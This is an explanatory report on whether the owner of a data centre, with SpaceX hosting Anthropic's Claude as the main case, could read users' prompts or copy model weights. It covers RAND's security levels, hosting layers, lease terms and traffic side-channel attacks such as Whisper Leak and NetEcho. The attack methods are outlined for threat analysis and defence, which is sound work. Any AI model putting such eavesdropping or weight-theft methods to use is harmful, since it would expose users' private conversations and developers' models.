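# Could a wealthy owner of data centres read or take frontier AI models, and what prevents it?

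## What does the owner of a data centre control when someone else's AI model runs there?

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. The companies that build these models usually rent at least some of the computers that run them. Those computers are in data centres, which are large buildings full of servers, and many data centres belong to technology companies that also sell their own AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gets its computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's SpaceX, according to its stock-market prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). In this report, the host is the company that owns or operates the computers, and the tenant is the AI company that rents them to run its model. The owner is the person who controls the host, if any one person does.

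An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are adjusted during training on enormous amounts of data until the model performs well. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the American research organisation RAND, explains that a thief would want this file more than anything else the developer has, because it condenses everything the developer spent on data, research and computing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts that cost at hundreds of millions of dollars for closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. To use the model, someone who has the file needs only computers to run it on and the architecture, which is the plan for how the numbers combine. An owner of data centres already has the computers and might be able to work out the architecture from the file itself.

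While a trained model is answering requests, which is called inference, its weights and the user's conversation are both on the host's hardware. Noor, Rafee and colleagues (2026) describe two phases of inference in *LLMs in Cloud*. The machine first processes the user's whole prompt at once. It then produces the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and has to read through the entire set of weights again for each token. It also keeps a working record of the conversation so far, which can fill tens of gigabytes for long documents and exchanges. The weights and this record are held in the memory of accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic, so a tenant cannot keep the weights on its own machines and rent only the arithmetic.

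A server also holds the weights for a long time. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) points out that a server loads the weights when the service starts and keeps them unchanged until the service stops, and it may use one set to answer millions of requests. During training, the weights change constantly and the work tends to run on fewer, more tightly managed clusters, whereas inference needs many copies in many places.

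Traffic is the prompts that go in and the outputs that come back. It is tiny compared with the weights, which according to RAND had already reached terabytes in 2024, but it flows continuously and contains whatever users type.

### The layers of a rented data centre

A data centre running someone else's model has five layers. The lowest is the building, with its locks, guards, cameras, cooling and electricity. The second is the network of cables and switches that connects the servers to one another and to the outside world. The third is the servers and their firmware, the low-level code that starts a machine before any operating system loads. The fourth is the software the host uses to assign machines to customers and to restart and wipe those machines. Where tenants rent only part of a computer, this layer includes a hypervisor, a program that divides one physical machine into several virtual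 ones. The top layer is the tenant's own software, including the operating system, the program that runs the model, the model's weights and the keys that decrypt them.

Under bare-metal rental, the tenant gets whole physical servers and installs everything from the operating system upwards. The host keeps control of the building, the network and the hardware, and normally has a separate channel for switching machines on and off and reinstalling them. Renting virtual machines is similar, except that the host's hypervisor runs underneath the tenant's operating system. Jain and colleagues treat the two as comparable, assuming in both cases that the tenant can trust its own software stack but does not control the servers, the links between chips or the switches. Their paper proposes scrambling weights in memory so that a stolen snapshot is hard to reassemble. They concede that the method fails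 against anyone who fully controls the operating system, hypervisor or firmware of the machines that serve the model. This limitation matters much more when the attacker is the host than when it is another tenant, because the host may have supplied both the hypervisor and the firmware.

The host controls more in a managed cloud service. Customers send their prompts to the cloud company, whose own software receives them, passes them to the model and handles billing. Amazon sells access to Claude this way through a service named Bedrock. The host then operates most of the top layer as well as the four below it, and the AI company depends on the host's internal rules to keep the host's staff away from weights and traffic. The exact split differs between contracts, but software written by the host can usually reach both in a managed service, whereas a host that rents out bare metal has the hardware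 but would still need to find a way to get at them.

An AI company can have "its own" data centres while another company still controls the bottom layers. Anthropic (2025) announced a $50 billion programme with Fluidstack, a data-centre company, to build custom sites in Texas and New York. Its October 2026 prospectus describes a wider plan, Anthropic Direct. Forlini reports that under this plan outside partners will secure the land, power and facilities, manage the sites and lease the computing to Anthropic. These arrangements change which company controls the bottom layers, and a landlord that does not compete with its tenant has less reason to look at the tenant's models.

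Even without prying, any data centre owner can see how many machines a tenant rents, when they are busy and how much electricity they use. Anthropic warns its investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft may "gain insight" into its business and computing needs, which could inform their competitive strategies.

### One person who can give the order

Security engineers start from a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is and what he is able and willing to do. The attacker here is one person who can give orders to the host's staff, is willing to break contracts, can pay any fine and has allies in government. This is a deliberate worst case and describes no one in particular. There is no public evidence that SpaceX has read Anthropic's traffic or taken Claude's weights. Assuming the worst case excludes defences that work only on people who care about being sued, and leaves those that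 would work anyway.

The owner does not have the tenant's keys or passwords and cannot give orders to the tenant's engineers. He also cannot do the work himself, so he has to act through employees who understand the machines.

Three different things he might order tend to run together in public discussion:

- **Observing traffic**: reading the prompts and outputs as they pass through or sit in memory. This would yield users' secrets, and also a supply of the model's answers on which to train a rival model, a technique known as distillation.
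- **Copying weights**: moving the file, or enough of the accelerators' memory to rebuild it, to a place the tenant does not control. The owner would have to succeed only once, but he would have to move a great deal of data.
- **Withholding or reclaiming the machines**: cutting the power, ending the lease, or giving the servers to someone else.

Withdrawing the compute is by far the easiest of the three, since the host already controls the machines, and it is the only one that Musk has publicly reserved the right to do. He wrote that SpaceX "reserves the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity, though Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, found it unclear whether the contract contains such a clause. SpaceX's stock-market filing, which Willison (2026) quotes, discloses that either side may end the agreements on 90 days' notice.

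Reclaiming the machines gives the owner power over the tenant, but it does not by itself give the owner the model. The tenant has other copies of the weights. Accelerator memory loses its contents when the power goes, and the owner cannot read a copy left on a disk if the tenant encrypted it and holds the keys elsewhere. An owner who seized the servers while they were running would be closer to getting the weights, but would still have to copy them off the machines, though with less need for secrecy.

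The third act could lead indirectly to the other two. RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes "organizational leverage attacks", in which an adversary gains financial or legal leverage over a company and uses it to force the company to grant access. RAND had investors and grant-givers in mind, but a data centre owner has the same kind of leverage over a tenant that cannot find as many chips anywhere else. The owner could ask for terms that the tenant would refuse from anyone else. Nothing public suggests that an owner has tried this.

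A hostile owner could also sabotage a model by tampering with it or its answers, which is a separate danger from reading or taking the model.

### Why he is neither a hacker nor a rogue employee

Most discussion of the theft of model weights uses a scale that RAND published in 2024. The scale sorts attackers into five categories of "operational capacity" and defines a security level for each, SL1 to SL5, as the protection a system needs to stop attackers in that category. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the attacker definitions unchanged.

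| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation | Access at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | None |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | None |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one insider with far less | None for the syndicate; substantial for the insider |
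| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | State resources, such as legal cover and interception of communications |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | As SL4, plus state infrastructure and access built up over decades |

RAND's scale of attackers has no row for the owner of a data centre. Each category on the scale has all the abilities of the less capable ones, and RAND advised readers to adapt the scale if their attacker looks different, as the owner does. A hacker starts outside and risks setting off an alarm at every step inwards. A rogue employee starts inside, but is alone and short of money, and has to hide from an employer who would stop him. The owner is the employer, can match the budget of the table's bottom row, and starts with the building, the network and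 the servers. However, he may have far fewer secret software flaws to exploit than a spy agency, and he has less access to the tenant's own systems than RAND's example of an insider, a senior member of the AI company's research team. People disagree about whether a host's technicians count as insiders at all.

Several of the defences RAND recommends are carried out by the host. At SL1, the entry under physical security is "data centers of cloud providers", which is sensible advice for a small company worried about theft by outsiders. At SL2, guards admit only authorised people, and at SL3, someone sweeps the premises for unauthorised devices. If the owner is the attacker, he decides who is authorised and his staff do the sweeping. The measures that still work without the host's cooperation appear mostly at SL4. They are hardware limits on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the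 weights, and confidential computing, in which the chip prevents the host from reading data while it is being processed.

RAND's feasibility estimates for each attack also include the attacker's willingness to attempt it, given the cost and the risk of being caught. That willingness should be low for a listed company with a reputation to lose. This threat model assumes the owner is willing, so the feasibility of some attacks that look unlikely on RAND's scoring depends only on engineering.

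RAND's 38 attack routes include vendors with access to a company's information, and access that an organisation's own leaders approve. One of its examples, Operation Rubicon, is close to the case of a data centre owner. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and for decades read the secrets of governments that had bought its products and wrongly treated the company as neutral. The agencies didn't have to break into the supplier because they owned it. Most of RAND's analysis is about foreign states acting in secret, but it warns that companies will find it significantly harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services use state power on their own soil. This warning is relevant to an owner with allies in government.

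Later work has mostly extended the scale rather than replaced it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues keep the 2024 levels for weights and add a parallel set for research ideas, which leak through conversation as well as through computers. The top level, SL5, has changed most. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach it. In March 2026 a cross-industry task force published a first draft of the requirements, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), with 2028 or 2029 as the target for meeting them. The draft protects a model's inputs and outputs as well as its weights, so it covers observing a model as well as copying it. It also requires accelerators that keep the model safe when an attacker has taken over the surrounding server or attacks the chip physically, and it notes that commercial chipmakers leave physical attacks out of their own threat models. These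 accelerator requirements would help against an owner. The draft also requires people to work in pairs around the most sensitive machines, which lets one technician stop a rogue colleague but would help less against an owner, who could give both the same order.

People working on AI security mostly focus on threats other than the data centre's owner. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts what mattered most. A national strategy to deter theft and sabotage by foreign states came first. Confidential computing, which would work against a data centre's owner as well as a spy, came fourth.

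### Who hosts whom

Claude on SpaceX's machines is the most striking case because the owner is famous and runs a competitor, but the arrangement is common.

| Host | Others' frontier models | Its own models | Does one person control it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Claude, OpenAI's models | Nova | No |
| Google | Claude | Gemini | No; founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold most of the votes |
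| Microsoft | OpenAI's models, Claude | MAI | No |
| Oracle | OpenAI's models | No frontier model | Not outright; founder Larry Ellison is by far the largest shareholder |
| SpaceX | Claude | Grok | Yes, Elon Musk |
| G42 (United Arab Emirates) | Site announced for OpenAI in 2025 | Jais | Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, belongs to the ruling family |

Five of the six companies develop models themselves. Amazon, Microsoft, Google's DeepMind, G42 and xAI (the maker of Grok, now part of SpaceX) all appear in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares the published safety rules of twelve AI developers. Some compete with Anthropic more directly than others. Google's Gemini competes with Claude for the same customers, while G42's Jais, an Arabic and English model, hardly does. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have also invested large sums in Anthropic and buy its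 products, which gives them a stake in its success.

The last column matters more for this threat model than the second-to-last. Microsoft's chief executive could in principle order a theft too, but the board can dismiss him, and he would be risking other people's money for a gain that would mostly go to others. Musk comes closest to being someone whose orders nobody inside the company can overrule.

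Anthropic has built software that spreads its work across different chips at different cloud companies, partly so that it depends less on any one supplier. This weakens a host's threat to withhold machines, because the work can move elsewhere. But it also increases the risk that someone copies the model, because several hosts may hold the same weights at once and a thief needs access to only one host.

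## What is publicly known about Claude running on Elon Musk's data centres?

At a developer conference in San Francisco on 6 May 2026, Anthropic announced that it would use all the capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre near Memphis, Tennessee, making SpaceX one of Claude's hosts. According to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX*, the deal covered more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, the chips that run Claude, all within the month. Anthropic also relaxed usage limits that had annoyed its paying customers.

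Anthropic was short of computing capacity, and SpaceX had more than it could use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the conference that revenue and usage had grown at an annualised rate of 80-fold in the first quarter, when the company had planned for tenfold. xAI built Colossus 1 in 2024 to train Grok, and SpaceX acquired the site when it bought xAI in early 2026. Grok never attracted enough users to fill it. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* cites a report that the company was using only 11% of its chips' potential, though low demand may not explain all of that. Tom's Hardware suggests that Colossus 1 was also poorly suited to training Grok because it contains several types of GPU. A mixture causes less trouble in inference, because each copy of a model can run on a group of matching chips.

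SiliconANGLE reported in *Anthropic to use SpaceX’s Colossus 1 supercomputer for inference* (2026) that Anthropic planned to use Colossus 1 for inference, processing requests from subscribers to Claude Pro and Max, its paid plans for individuals.

Later in May, Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief compute officer, announced in a post that the deal had grown to include a second site, Colossus 2. When Verdict asked for more, Anthropic referred it to his remarks. Anthropic took the whole of Colossus 1, but SpaceX was training its own next model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2, according to the stock-market filing that Willison quotes. Claude therefore shares the second site with a direct competitor, and neither company has explained how they keep the two apart.

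### The price and the exits

SpaceX disclosed on 20 May, in documents for its stock-market listing, that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month for computing through May 2029, with a discount in May and June while SpaceX brought the machines into service. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) put the three-year total at nearly $45 billion, and many reports treated that total as a commitment. Musk disputed this in posts covered by The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. He described a 180-day lease that either side could cancel on 90 days' notice, and wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term.

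The two descriptions are compatible. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter's close reading of both companies' filings, quotes the notice terms in SpaceX's final prospectus of 12 June. Neither side could give notice during the first three months, and after that either could leave on 90 days' notice. The lease was therefore certain to last only about 180 days, but would run until May 2029 if nobody gave notice. The prospectus also raised the number of GPUs to about 325,000 across the two sites.

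By the autumn the deal was much bigger. In late September Reuters saw a version of Anthropic's listing documents that put the deal's maximum value at $84.5 billion, according to IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), a Chinese news report. When Anthropic filed publicly on 26 October, the maximum was $120.5 billion. The companies had signed and amended several agreements between May and October, and had pushed back the first date for giving notice to end the deal.

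| | SpaceX's terms, June 2026 | Anthropic's terms, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly price at full delivery | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion, expected from December |
| Total if nobody leaves early | About $45 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| End date | May 2029 | Some time in 2029 |
| First date for giving notice | About August 2026 | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
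| Earliest exit | Early November 2026 | Early April and end of May 2027 |

As of early December 2026, neither side can give ordinary notice, though that changes for one of the agreements in January. Anthropic amended its filing on 2 November, and *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the exit dates stayed the same. Another version, filed on 10 November, repeated the $120.5 billion figure. No later change to the agreements has become public.

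The two sides' plans for 2027 are less clear. Cape Fear Advisors expects Anthropic to give up SpaceX's capacity first, because Anthropic has told investors that it plans to replace expensive short-term computing with cheaper long-term capacity. This is the newsletter's assumption, not an announced plan. On 22 November, however, Seyfferth (2026) reported in *Musk* that Musk had said Anthropic wanted another 10 gigawatts from SpaceX. That is about as much as Musk expected to add in all of 2027, and SpaceX had only about 1.7 gigawatts running at the end of September.

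SpaceX has not published the text of the agreements, so outsiders have to rely on summaries. American companies must file certain important contracts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock-market regulator, and its staff asked SpaceX in late May whether it had considered filing these. SpaceX's lawyers answered on 1 June that the agreements were ordinary business and that SpaceX did not substantially depend on them. Their reasons were that either side could leave on 90 days' notice and that SpaceX could easily find other customers for the machines or use them for its own models.

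The lawyers' second reason was more plausible in June than it is now. In October, SpaceX reported that a customer it called "Customer B" had supplied 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue. *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg identified this customer as Anthropic. The SEC has not publicly required SpaceX to file the agreements, and Cape Fear Advisors found that no SpaceX filing since the June prospectus names Anthropic.

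Google rents machines from SpaceX too. It pays about $920 million a month under a lease that runs to June 2029, according to Begeek's *Elon Musk change de ton face à Anthropic* (2026), and it can leave on 90 days' notice from 2027. Kowalski (2026) reported on 28 November, in *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*, that Musk says Google also wants more. Google hosts Claude on its own machines. If it runs Gemini on the ones it rents, Musk's company hosts two competitors' models. Reflection AI, a smaller AI developer, has a lease from SpaceX with similar exit terms.

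### What Musk has said about his tenant

Musk's opinion of Anthropic has changed a lot in little more than a year. In September 2025 he wrote that "winning was never in the set of possible outcomes for Anthropic". In February 2026, when Anthropic announced a $380 billion valuation, he called its AI "misanthropic and evil".

Musk explained the May deal in a post, saying that he had spent time with Anthropic's senior staff and that "no one set off my evil detector". He added that Claude would "probably be good" so long as the company examined itself critically. He also wrote that SpaceX had already moved its own training to Colossus 2 and so could spare the older site. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* quotes the post.

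Around the same time, Musk made the remark that worried people most, about reclaiming the compute if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. Willison (2026) objected in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* that Musk alone would judge whether it had done harm.

It is still unknown whether the contract gives SpaceX this right. The summaries the two companies have filed cover price, length and notice, but do not mention harm to humanity. That is weak evidence against such a clause, since companies leave out most of a contract when they summarise it for investors. Many hosting contracts let the host suspend a customer who breaks its acceptable-use rules, and Musk may have had something like that in mind.

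A harm clause would matter most before January 2027, because neither side can end the lease by ordinary notice until then. After that, SpaceX can end it for any reason with 90 days' notice, so the clause would only spare it the notice period.

In July Musk replied to a user of X, his social network, who had written that Musk could "kill" Anthropic if he chose. Musk said he had been "clearly wrong" about the company and that it was now the leader in AI, and added, "I would never cut them off in a way that hurt them badly", according to Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (2026). As evidence of his character, he pointed out that Tesla, his car company, had opened its patents and charging network to competitors, and that SpaceX launches rival satellites without charging extra, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk Says He Was Wrong About Anthropic, Calls It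 AI Leader*.

These precedents are real, but they concern sharing things Musk already owned, and a post on X does not bind SpaceX. The wording also leaves room for cutting Anthropic off in a way that does it little harm. The promise is about keeping the service running, and neither it nor Musk's other reported remarks about the deal mention reading traffic or copying weights.

By November the argument was about money. Chamath Palihapitiya, a venture capitalist, said on a podcast that SpaceX could wait until computing was scarce, give notice, and offer the same machines back at two or three times the price, leaving Anthropic little choice but to pay. Musk answered that the notice clause worked both ways, since SpaceX would earn less if computing became plentiful, and that neither side should complain about the outcome. IT之家's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026) reported the exchange. Three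 days later, after reports that Anthropic might stop renting in mid-2027, Musk wrote that SpaceX would gladly take the machines back but that he expected the opposite, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026).

Palihapitiya's scenario requires only the kind of leverage that RAND lists as a form of attack, without theft or breach of contract. When the deal was new, Andrew Moore, a former head of AI at Google's cloud business, told Fortune (2026) that whoever controls the data centre "really does control the application of artificial intelligence right now". He predicted that the arrangement would put some stress on both sides.

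### What the companies have disclosed about security

Very little is publicly known about Claude running on Elon Musk's data centres. The most direct complaint comes from flyingpenguin's *Anthropic Gives Your Data to Elon Musk*, a furious blog post written soon after the announcement. It points out that neither company's announcement mentions how they isolate data, whether the customer manages its own encryption keys, or whether anyone has treated the data centre's operator as a possible attacker. The post goes much too far when it treats Musk's remark about reclaiming the compute as a written clause, and when it asserts that SpaceX can see Claude's traffic without offering evidence about how Anthropic has set up the machines. But its complaint about the announcements is fair, and neither company appears to have answered it in public.

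The lack of public detail about security does not show whether it is good or bad. Companies often keep their defences private because the details would help an attacker, and Anthropic may have negotiated strong protections that it prefers not to describe. Outsiders can only draw conclusions from the public facts.

SpaceX's description of its contracts with Anthropic leaves open who administers the servers. It calls them "Cloud Services Agreements" that give Anthropic access to computing capacity. This could mean bare-metal rental, virtual machines or something more closely managed. Bare metal seems most likely at Colossus 1, because Anthropic has the whole site, so SpaceX doesn't need a hypervisor, and Anthropic already has software for running Claude on other companies' hardware. If this guess is right, Anthropic's engineers control the operating system and everything above it, and SpaceX's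 staff control only the layers below.

Anthropic has not said publicly whether it encrypts the weights it stores in Memphis and keeps the keys on its own machines. Neither company has said whether confidential computing is switched on. Some of Nvidia's recent chips, including the H100 and H200, offer it, but a tenant has to choose to use it.

Some of Claude's weights must be on SpaceX's machines, but neither company has disclosed which models are there. Anthropic could limit the damage from a theft by sending only its smaller models to Memphis and keeping its strongest ones on hardware it trusts more. This was plausible in May, when Colossus 1 was a quick fix for a shortage. It is less plausible for a lease that will soon cost $3.1 billion a month, because Anthropic would be paying that much for machines it could not use for the models its customers most want.

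Anthropic publishes a list of its subprocessors, which business customers read to learn where their data may go. Its *Data Processing Addendum*, part of its contracts with those customers, defines subprocessors as entities that Anthropic engages to process customers' personal data. StackPosture's *Anthropic subprocessors* (2026) lists 18 companies as of 10 June 2026, and ConductAtlas (2026), a service that archives companies' terms, recorded 20 on 21 July. Neither version included SpaceX or xAI. In mid-October, when SpaceX had been supplying Anthropic for five months, ConductAtlas archived the list again, and its automated summary named only Amazon, Google and Microsoft as cloud providers.

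SpaceX's absence from the list has several possible explanations, but none fits perfectly. Anthropic may have been slow to update the list, but it added two identity-checking companies, Persona and Yoti, between June and July. It may send SpaceX only individual subscribers' traffic, but the list is evidently not limited to business products, since Persona and Yoti serve only individual subscribers. The most likely explanation seems to be that Anthropic regards SpaceX as supplying machines without processing anyone's data. This would make most sense if Anthropic had encrypted the data so that SpaceX's staff could not decrypt it. However, the list includes Amazon, Google and Microsoft under cloud infrastructure, so Anthropic does not leave out every company that supplies machines. Customers cannot tell from the list whether their prompts pass through Memphis.

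### Who at SpaceX could refuse him

Musk is SpaceX's chief executive and controls its shareholder vote. When SpaceX applied to the Federal Communications Commission in 2016 to launch its internet satellites, it reported that a trust of Musk's held 54% of the stock and 78% of the votes. The percentages differ because some shares carry more votes than others. They will have changed since then, because SpaceX issued new shares to buy xAI and to list on the stock market.

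Anthropic is controlled differently. Under the structure in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders will have 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A separate trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, can choose a majority of the directors. If Amodei gave an improper order and the board objected, he could not replace the board by himself.

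The board offers much less protection at SpaceX, because Musk holds most of the votes and can choose the directors. A director who learned of an order to copy Claude could argue, resign or go to the authorities, but Musk could replace a director who tried to block the order.

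## Can the owner read what users and the model say to each other?

A tenant's traffic is encrypted for nearly all of its journey, but the model has to process it inside the owner's servers. There it is in plaintext (readable form) unless the tenant uses confidential computing. How easily the owner could reach it depends mostly on how the tenant rents the machines.

### The path of one prompt

Suppose an engineer pastes an unreleased product plan into Claude and asks for criticism. The table shows the path such a prompt takes through a typical AI service on bare metal, without confidential computing. Anthropic has not published this much detail about the path prompts take through its own service.

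| Where the text is | Is it encrypted? | Who holds the key? | What the host could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between the laptop and the service's front end | Yes | The browser and the front end | Nothing, if the front end is elsewhere |
| In the front end | No | – | Nothing, if the front end is elsewhere |
| Between the front end and the host's data centre | Normally | The tenant's software at both ends | Packet sizes and timing |
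| In the server's main memory | No | – | Everything, if staff can get into the running machine |
| In the accelerator's memory | No | – | The same, as numbers computed from the text |
| Between servers working on the same request | Often not | – | Those numbers, copied from the switches |
| In logs and caches on disk | If the tenant chooses | The tenant, if it keeps the keys elsewhere | File sizes and times |

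The browser's encryption, TLS (Transport Layer Security), protects text only until it reaches the other end of the connection, where it becomes readable again. That end may belong to neither Anthropic nor the data centre's host. The copy of Anthropic's subprocessor list that ConductAtlas archived in July lists Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, as routing traffic for all Claude products from locations near the customer. Such companies usually decrypt traffic to filter out attacks, then encrypt it again before sending it on.

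The front end checks the user's account and chooses a server to do the work. In a managed service such as Amazon's Bedrock, the host runs the front end, so the host already has the text. In Memphis, Anthropic's own front end presumably sends the prompt through a second encrypted connection to Anthropic's software on a SpaceX server.

That server then has both the prompt and the connection's key in its main memory. It has to decrypt the prompt because ordinary chips cannot do useful arithmetic on encrypted text. Homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on data without decrypting it, can be up to 10,000 times slower, according to *Fortify Your Foundations* (Chrapek, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2024).

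If the tenant rents virtual machines, the host's hypervisor can copy their memory while they run. Cloud companies routinely do this to move customers between physical machines. On bare metal, the host has no hypervisor to use, so its staff would have to plant something such as altered firmware or a device in the server that reads memory directly. This takes skill and leaves physical or digital traces, but the staff have unsupervised access to the building.

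Chrapek and colleagues assume that a rogue administrator could take prompts from the network or the server and would be hard to catch at the scale of a cloud. They treat the cloud company as a separate adversary that might break its contracts by training other models on customers' data. In their analysis, the AI company should trust only the hardware.

The host may also be able to read conversations from the traffic between servers. Noor and colleagues describe services that process the prompt on one group of machines and generate the answer on another, so the working record of the conversation has to cross the network. Tenants often leave these links unencrypted for speed, and the host owns the switches. The record consists of numbers, but someone who has the model's weights can recover the words by trying possible tokens one at a time and checking which produces the same numbers. This method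 is therefore most useful to an owner who has already copied the model.

A conversation can also stay on the host's hardware after the user has read the answer. Services keep the working record so they don't have to recompute it when the user replies, and may move it from the accelerator to cheaper storage until then. If the tenant doesn't encrypt that copy, the host has more time to find and read it.

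Anthropic tells subscribers that it encrypts their data in transit and in storage, but this does not cover data while the model is processing it. The company also offers some business customers a record of each time an employee views their stored data. Anthropic's *Access Transparency* documentation describes this record as covering Anthropic's own personnel, so a SpaceX technician who read a server's memory would not appear in it.

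OpenAI discloses more than Anthropic about where its customers' text goes. OpenAI's *Sub-processor list* (2026) names Microsoft, CoreWeave, Oracle, Google, Amazon and Cerebras as infrastructure companies that process customer data. CoreWeave's main business is renting out GPUs, so a company can be listed for supplying machines. SpaceX's absence from Anthropic's list is therefore harder to explain as normal industry practice.

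### What encrypted traffic still reveals

If the owner cannot get into the servers, he can see only a message's metadata, meaning when it passed, how large it was, and which machines sent and received it. The total volume of messages adds little to what he can already see from how busy the machines are, but a sudden change in the pattern of traffic may reveal the launch of a new model.

Packet sizes can reveal some of the text of a chatbot's response because chatbots stream their responses, sending them in pieces as the model produces them. TLS hides the content of each piece but adds only a fixed amount to its length, so if a packet holds one token, its size shows how many letters the token has. In 2024 Weiss and colleagues trained a language model to guess sentences from these lengths. They reconstructed 27% of responses and inferred the topic of 53%, according to the summary in *Detecting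 Shadow AI* (2026).

In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) studied an easier question, whether an eavesdropper could tell that a conversation was about one particular subject, in this case the legality of money laundering. They had a language model write 100 versions of a question about it and sent each version 100 times to 28 commercial models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They recorded the encrypted replies and trained classifiers using only the sizes of the packets and the time between them. They then tested the classifiers on wordings of the money-laundering question that were not used in training.

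The score combines how many of the target conversations a classifier finds with how often its flags are correct. Guessing would score about 50%. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored at least 97%. The best score was 99% for Grok 2, 91% for Claude 3 Haiku and 71% for Amazon's Nova Lite, the most resistant model. Some services send several tokens in each packet, as Anthropic did with Haiku, which makes the pattern less clear but doesn't remove it.

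McDonald and Bar Or also projected that, if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned the target topic, a classifier set to catch one in five of those conversations would raise no false alarms for 17 models. They advise caution about this projection. Their caution is justified, because their sample had fewer than 12,000 unrelated questions, too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000. At that rate, about five of every six flagged conversations would be unrelated to the topic.

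The researchers tested three defences: adding random padding to each packet, sending tokens in batches, and injecting fake packets. For GPT-4o mini, each lowered the score by only three to five points, though batching worked much better for most of the other models tested. By November 2025, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and Musk's xAI had deployed fixes. Other companies declined or did not reply.

*NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to recover whole conversations despite such defences. The attacker first uses the target service as an ordinary customer and records the network traffic from known conversations. The attacker then finds the recordings that most resemble a victim's traffic and has a language model write an answer that fits the observed packet sizes. A second model infers the likely prompt from that answer, and the attacker uses each guess to refine the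 other over several rounds.

In tests on medical and legal applications, this method recovered about 70% of the information in each conversation on average. But Zhang and colleagues chose fields in which many conversations resemble one another. An unreleased product plan would be harder to recover, because the attacker would have nothing similar on record. They also counted a recovered text as a success if it was at least 50% similar in meaning to the original, so a reconstruction that got a patient's complaint right and the dose wrong might still count.

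Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, measured several kinds of leak with one method, using 60,000 exchanges with ten small open models on their own server. Given only the timing and size of the replies, a classifier could tell which of six kinds of task the user had set, such as writing code or summarising, 67% of the time, compared with 17% by chance. Identifying the model was much easier, with an accuracy of about 96%.

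The same study looked at teams of AI agents, programs that call a model repeatedly to carry out a task. The classifier identified which of ten kinds of task a team was doing about 85% of the time. Without any information about packet sizes, it was still right 54% to 59% of the time, because the timing of the calls differs between tasks such as fixing software and analysing a contract. Padding would not hide that timing. This matters for Claude because much of its traffic comes from coding agents.

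In these experiments the eavesdropper could watch one user's connection on its own. A data centre's host would probably see the front end's connections, which may mix many users' requests together, and would have to separate them first. But the host can watch for months and can buy accounts to send test prompts. *Detecting Shadow AI* notes that traffic analysis needs separately trained classifiers for each provider and gives only probable answers. It is a poor substitute for getting into the servers if the owner wants the actual words, and would be more useful for deciding which servers to try to get into.

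### Reading one person or reading everyone

An owner might want everything that passes through his machines, or only what a particular senator or rival engineer has typed. He can collect everything without knowing who the users are, and the volume of text is manageable. If each of the roughly 325,000 GPUs in SpaceX's June prospectus produced 1,000 tokens a second, the answers would total about 1.5 gigabytes a second. A single fast network cable in a data centre can carry many times that, and about five large hard disks could hold a day's worth. The difficulty is getting plaintext out of thousands of servers without the tenant noticing.

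Following one user's messages is also harder because a load balancer, the software that spreads requests across machines, may send them to different servers, and Anthropic can also send them to a different host. The front end can remove the user's name, account and internet address before it passes the prompt on, leaving only a random number to match the answer to the request. A technician inside one server would then see the text without the sender's identity attached.

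Load balancing gives less protection than it seems to. If the owner has compromised 1% of the servers and each request goes to one at random, the chance of catching at least one of a user's 50 requests is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. For 200 requests it is about 87%. One request may reveal the whole conversation up to that point, because chat services normally resend it to the model with each new message. Services also have a reason to keep sending a user to the same server, which already holds the working record of the conversation.

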